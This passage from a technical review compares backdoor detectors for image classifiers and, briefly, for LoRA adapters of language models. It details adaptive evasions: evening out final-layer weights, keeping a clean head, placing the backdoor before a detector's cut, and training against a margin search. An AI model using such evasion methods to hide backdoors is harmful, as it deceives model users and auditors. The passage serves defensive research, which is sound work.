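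A trigger search would give more independent evidence because it runs the whole network and produces a trigger that someone can inspect. HTell and DFBScanner also identify the suspected target class, so the search could start there. Neural Cleanse took about 98 seconds per class on traffic signs in the 2026 comparison. It needs clean images, which uploads often lack, but collecting them or requesting them from uploaders is more realistic for 308 uploads than for 10,000. The search would miss many triggers that aren't small patches, so failing to find one wouldn't show that a model is clean.

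Fields and colleagues hoped that people would use DQ alongside more complicated methods, but they tested it only alone. In the 2026 papers, Yu and colleagues also score each detector separately. Wang and colleagues tested one combination, which flagged a CIFAR-10 model if either ABS or PT-RED did. It caught 259 of 300 backdoored models, more than either detector caught alone, but it also flagged a third of the clean ones. A two-step scan flags a model only if both detectors do, so it should raise fewer false alarms than either detector alone but miss more backdoors. The reduction in false alarms depends on how often the two detectors wrongly flag the same clean models, which can't be worked out from their separate error rates.

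## When the attacker knows the detector

The error rates so far come from attackers who made no effort to escape the detector under test. But the detection methods are published, so an adaptive attacker can learn how a detector works and train a model to pass it. The DQ, DFBScanner, HTell, FreeEagle and MM-BD papers each test their own method against such attackers, and the results range from a small drop in detection to almost complete failure.

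The defender's main decision is which layers to inspect. DQ and DFBScanner read only the final layer and HTell tests only the head, so an attacker can escape all three by keeping the backdoor in earlier layers. FreeEagle and BARBIE cover everything after a cut in the middle of the network, and MM-BD's search runs through the whole network.

### Evening out the weights

In the paper that introduced DQ, Fields and colleagues trained backdoored traffic-sign classifiers while keeping the target row's average weight close to the average of the other rows. The target's average no longer stood out, but accuracy on clean signs fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the trigger's success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%.

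The accuracy loss of about two points means 75% more mistakes on clean signs (4.2% instead of 2.4%). Fields and colleagues suggest that the lower accuracy could reveal the attack on tasks where people know how well a normal network does. But to measure accuracy, the defender needs labelled pictures, which DQ's defender doesn't have.

The attack also left a new pattern in the target row. In the adapted models, many of that row's weights had moved to nearly the same small negative value, which offset the higher weights in the rest of the row. In the other models Fields and colleagues trained on this data, the weights of each row spread fairly symmetrically, with many near zero. Fields and colleagues say the pattern is easy to spot by eye, but they didn't build a test for it. An attacker who knew about it could presumably train against it too.

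In 2026, Yu and colleagues tried a broader version of the attack, which keeps the weights and biases of all the classes close together. DFBScanner still caught 65% of the CIFAR-10 models and 57% of the traffic-sign models. In a similar test they ran on HTell, it caught 54% and 39%. Some of the trace may have survived because the final layer still has to tell the classes apart, so its rows can't become identical.

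### Leaving the head unchanged

A simpler evasion works much better. The attacker takes the head of a clean model, leaves it unchanged and plants the backdoor in the layers before it. The table shows the resulting changes for the two detectors, in percentage points. Both had caught roughly 90% or more of the ordinary backdoored models on the same datasets.

| Detector | Data | Change in clean accuracy | Change in trigger success | TPR |
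|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner | CIFAR-10 | −2.73 | −9.38 | 11.7% |
| DFBScanner | Traffic signs | −2.25 | −7.92 | 2.5% |
| HTell | CIFAR-10 | −0.19 | +0.49 | 10.7% |
| HTell | Traffic signs | −0.88 | +0.52 | 5.0% |

If a backdoored model's final layer comes from a clean model, a detector that reads only that layer has to give both models the same result. Yu and colleagues write that DFBScanner can still detect some of these backdoored models, but those detections are probably false alarms. It flagged 14 of the 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 6% of the clean ones. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance.

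When the final layer is clean, the earlier layers must turn the features of a triggered stop sign into those of a speed-limit sign.

HTell did much better on backdoored self-supervised encoders, although those attackers didn't modify the classifier either. The order of training may explain the difference. Users trained those classifiers on top of an encoder that already had the backdoor, so its effects could reach the head, whereas here the head existed before the backdoor.

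Against this attack, a pass from the detector is only weak evidence that a model is clean. If one model in 100 has a backdoor and every attacker leaves the head unchanged, a pass from HTell lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.9%. A pass usually lowers it to 0.01%.

### Two answers on what it costs the attacker

The two 2026 papers agree that leaving the head unchanged defeats both detectors, but they disagree about whether this weakens the attack. The DFBScanner paper reports that the trigger's success rate fell by more than nine points on CIFAR-10, and it describes the evasion as effective but damaging to the attack. The HTell paper reports that the success rate rose slightly, and it calls the evasion easy.

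This gap is odd, because the two papers come from the same group, use the same public toolkit and poison 10% of the training data. For the attack that evens out the weights, their figures for the loss in success rate differ by less than 0.6 points. The HTell test included a seventh network, SqueezeNet, but that can't account for the gap. If the other six networks lost nine points on average, SqueezeNet's success rate would have had to rise by about 60 points to cancel the loss, but most of the triggers already worked more than 90% of the time. The CIFAR-10 models trained for twice as long in one paper as in the other, but the traffic-sign models trained equally long in both, and their gap is still more than eight points.

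Even the larger drop in success rate might not deter an attacker, because a trigger that worked 95% of the time would still work about 86% of the time.

### Moving the inspection to earlier layers

A defender can respond by inspecting more of the network. Yu and colleagues fed HTell's random vectors into the network one block earlier, so the vectors passed through the last block of the feature extractor as well as the head. The TPR against models with an unchanged head went back up to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on traffic signs. Against models with evened-out weights, it rose to 79% and 69%.

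They kept the settings chosen for the head and think that new ones might improve the results further. But they don't report how many clean models the test flagged after they moved it. Random vectors may produce quite different scores when they enter a block earlier, so a threshold chosen for the head could also flag many clean models. Without that false positive rate, it isn't clear how much of the recovery is real.

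DQ and DFBScanner are harder to apply to earlier layers than HTell, whose vectors produce class scores whichever layer they enter. DQ and DFBScanner both compare one row of weights per class, and only the final layer has such rows. Yu and colleagues accept that DFBScanner would have to inspect earlier layers, but they don't explain what it would compare there.

An attacker who expects the move could leave the last block unchanged as well. The HTell paper doesn't test this, but Fu and colleagues tested a similar attack on FreeEagle. Their attacker confined the backdoor to the layers before a chosen point, while FreeEagle's cut stayed at layer 8 of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. FreeEagle's TPR was 0.88 without evasion. It fell to 0.76 when the attacker's point was layer 14, to 0.67 at layer 11 and to 0.43 at layer 8, where the backdoor lay entirely before the cut. On traffic signs, the TPR fell from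 0.99 to 0.44 when the attacker's point and FreeEagle's cut were both at layer 10 of GoogLeNet.

However, the attack failed in that last case. Its success rate dropped to about 5%, compared with about 2% for random guessing among 43 classes, so most of the models that FreeEagle missed there were hardly dangerous. Fu and colleagues therefore advise defenders to cut early, so that a backdoor placed before the cut barely works.

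That is the best evidence that choosing an earlier layer protects the defender, but the test covered only one way of planting the backdoor, on two networks. All the triggers in the test were meant to work on every class, and FreeEagle has more trouble with class-specific triggers. A more skilful attacker might also keep the trigger working from earlier layers.

Zhang and colleagues tried cutting each of two networks at three points and found that BARBIE usually worked best with the middle cut. They suggest that early layers don't represent the classes well enough and that late layers mix the features with label information. A defender who moves the cut earlier to stop an adaptive attacker may therefore miss more ordinary backdoors.

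For language models too, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that how well a detector separates clean from backdoored adapters depends more on which layer it inspects than on moderate changes in the adapter's rank. Khilar could still read triggers from the weights when attackers avoided some of the inspected layers, but not when they avoided all of them or trained against the score.

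### Training against a search

Moving the backdoor to another layer doesn't help against MM-BD, because its search covers the whole network. An attacker has to change the margins instead. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker with full control of training, who fine-tuned a backdoored classifier to keep the target class's maximum margin small. With enough weight on that goal, MM-BD no longer detected the model. Clean accuracy and the trigger's success rate both fell moderately.

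The attack was slow because the attacker had to keep searching for the largest margin during training. One pass through the training data took 62 minutes, while an ordinary 60-pass training run took 35 minutes in total. But a single pass of the attack could be enough to make the model undetectable.

In a stronger version, the attacker also raised the margins of the other classes. The model's clean accuracy was 88.75%, and its trigger worked 96% of the time. MM-BD gave it a p-value of 0.34, far above the 0.05 threshold. One pass took 10.7 hours because the attacker had to search for every class's margin. The same attack on a model with 200 classes would take much longer.

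Wang and colleagues stress how time-consuming this is. The time is a weak deterrent for a ten-class model, since the attacker only has to do it once and can leave it running overnight.

Wang and colleagues' repair method held up better than their detector, MM-BD. It uses a few clean images to set an upper limit on each neuron's activation. After the repair, the triggers from the first version of the attack worked only 2.3% of the time on average, and the models' clean accuracy averaged 85.8%. A user with some clean images could therefore repair a model even if MM-BD had passed it. They don't report a repair result for the stronger version of the attack.

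FreeEagle was harder to evade in this way. Fu and colleagues had the attacker reduce the difference between the target class's probability and those of the other classes during training, which should hide the stray probability that FreeEagle measures. Its TPR fell only from 0.99 to 0.93 on traffic signs and from 0.88 to 0.82 on CIFAR-10.

BARBIE appears to do best, with an average TPR of 99.98% against what Zhang and colleagues call adaptive attacks. These attacks, such as Adaptive-Patch, aim to hide triggered images in the latent features, not to escape BARBIE, so the figure doesn't show how well BARBIE would detect a model trained to have normal competition scores. Attacks designed to escape one type of detector often fail against another. For example, MM-BD caught all three models in a test of an attack designed to defeat trigger reconstruction.

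### Is gradient search harder to evade?

Gradient search seems harder to evade than parameter analysis. An attacker can evade DQ just by controlling a simple average during training or, with even less effort, by leaving the head unchanged. Evading MM-BD made each pass through the data about 100 times slower. Moving the backdoor evaded FreeEagle but left a trigger that barely worked.

But MM-BD and FreeEagle also cover more of the network than the detectors that were easy to escape, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of gradients from the effect of coverage. HTell computes no gradients, yet it seems to have recovered most of its accuracy when it covered one more block. The number of layers covered may matter more than the use of gradients. Gradient search alone isn't enough, since Neural Cleanse misses most class-specific triggers even when the attacker doesn't train against it.

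The results are also hard to compare. The evidence for the stronger attack on MM-BD is a p-value for one model, while the tests of DFBScanner and HTell used hundreds of models. None of these experiments ran the same adaptive attack against both kinds of detector. Yu and colleagues list FreeEagle and DQ among the detectors that an attack can defeat by leaving the head unchanged, but they tested neither. Their claim follows for DQ, which reads only the final layer, but not for FreeEagle, which would still search the altered layers between its cut and the head.

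The detectors' own developers also ran all of these tests, and they have less reason than a real attacker to keep improving an attack that only partly works. Their results show that certain attacks succeed, but a detector that withstood two of its developers' attacks could still fail against a third.
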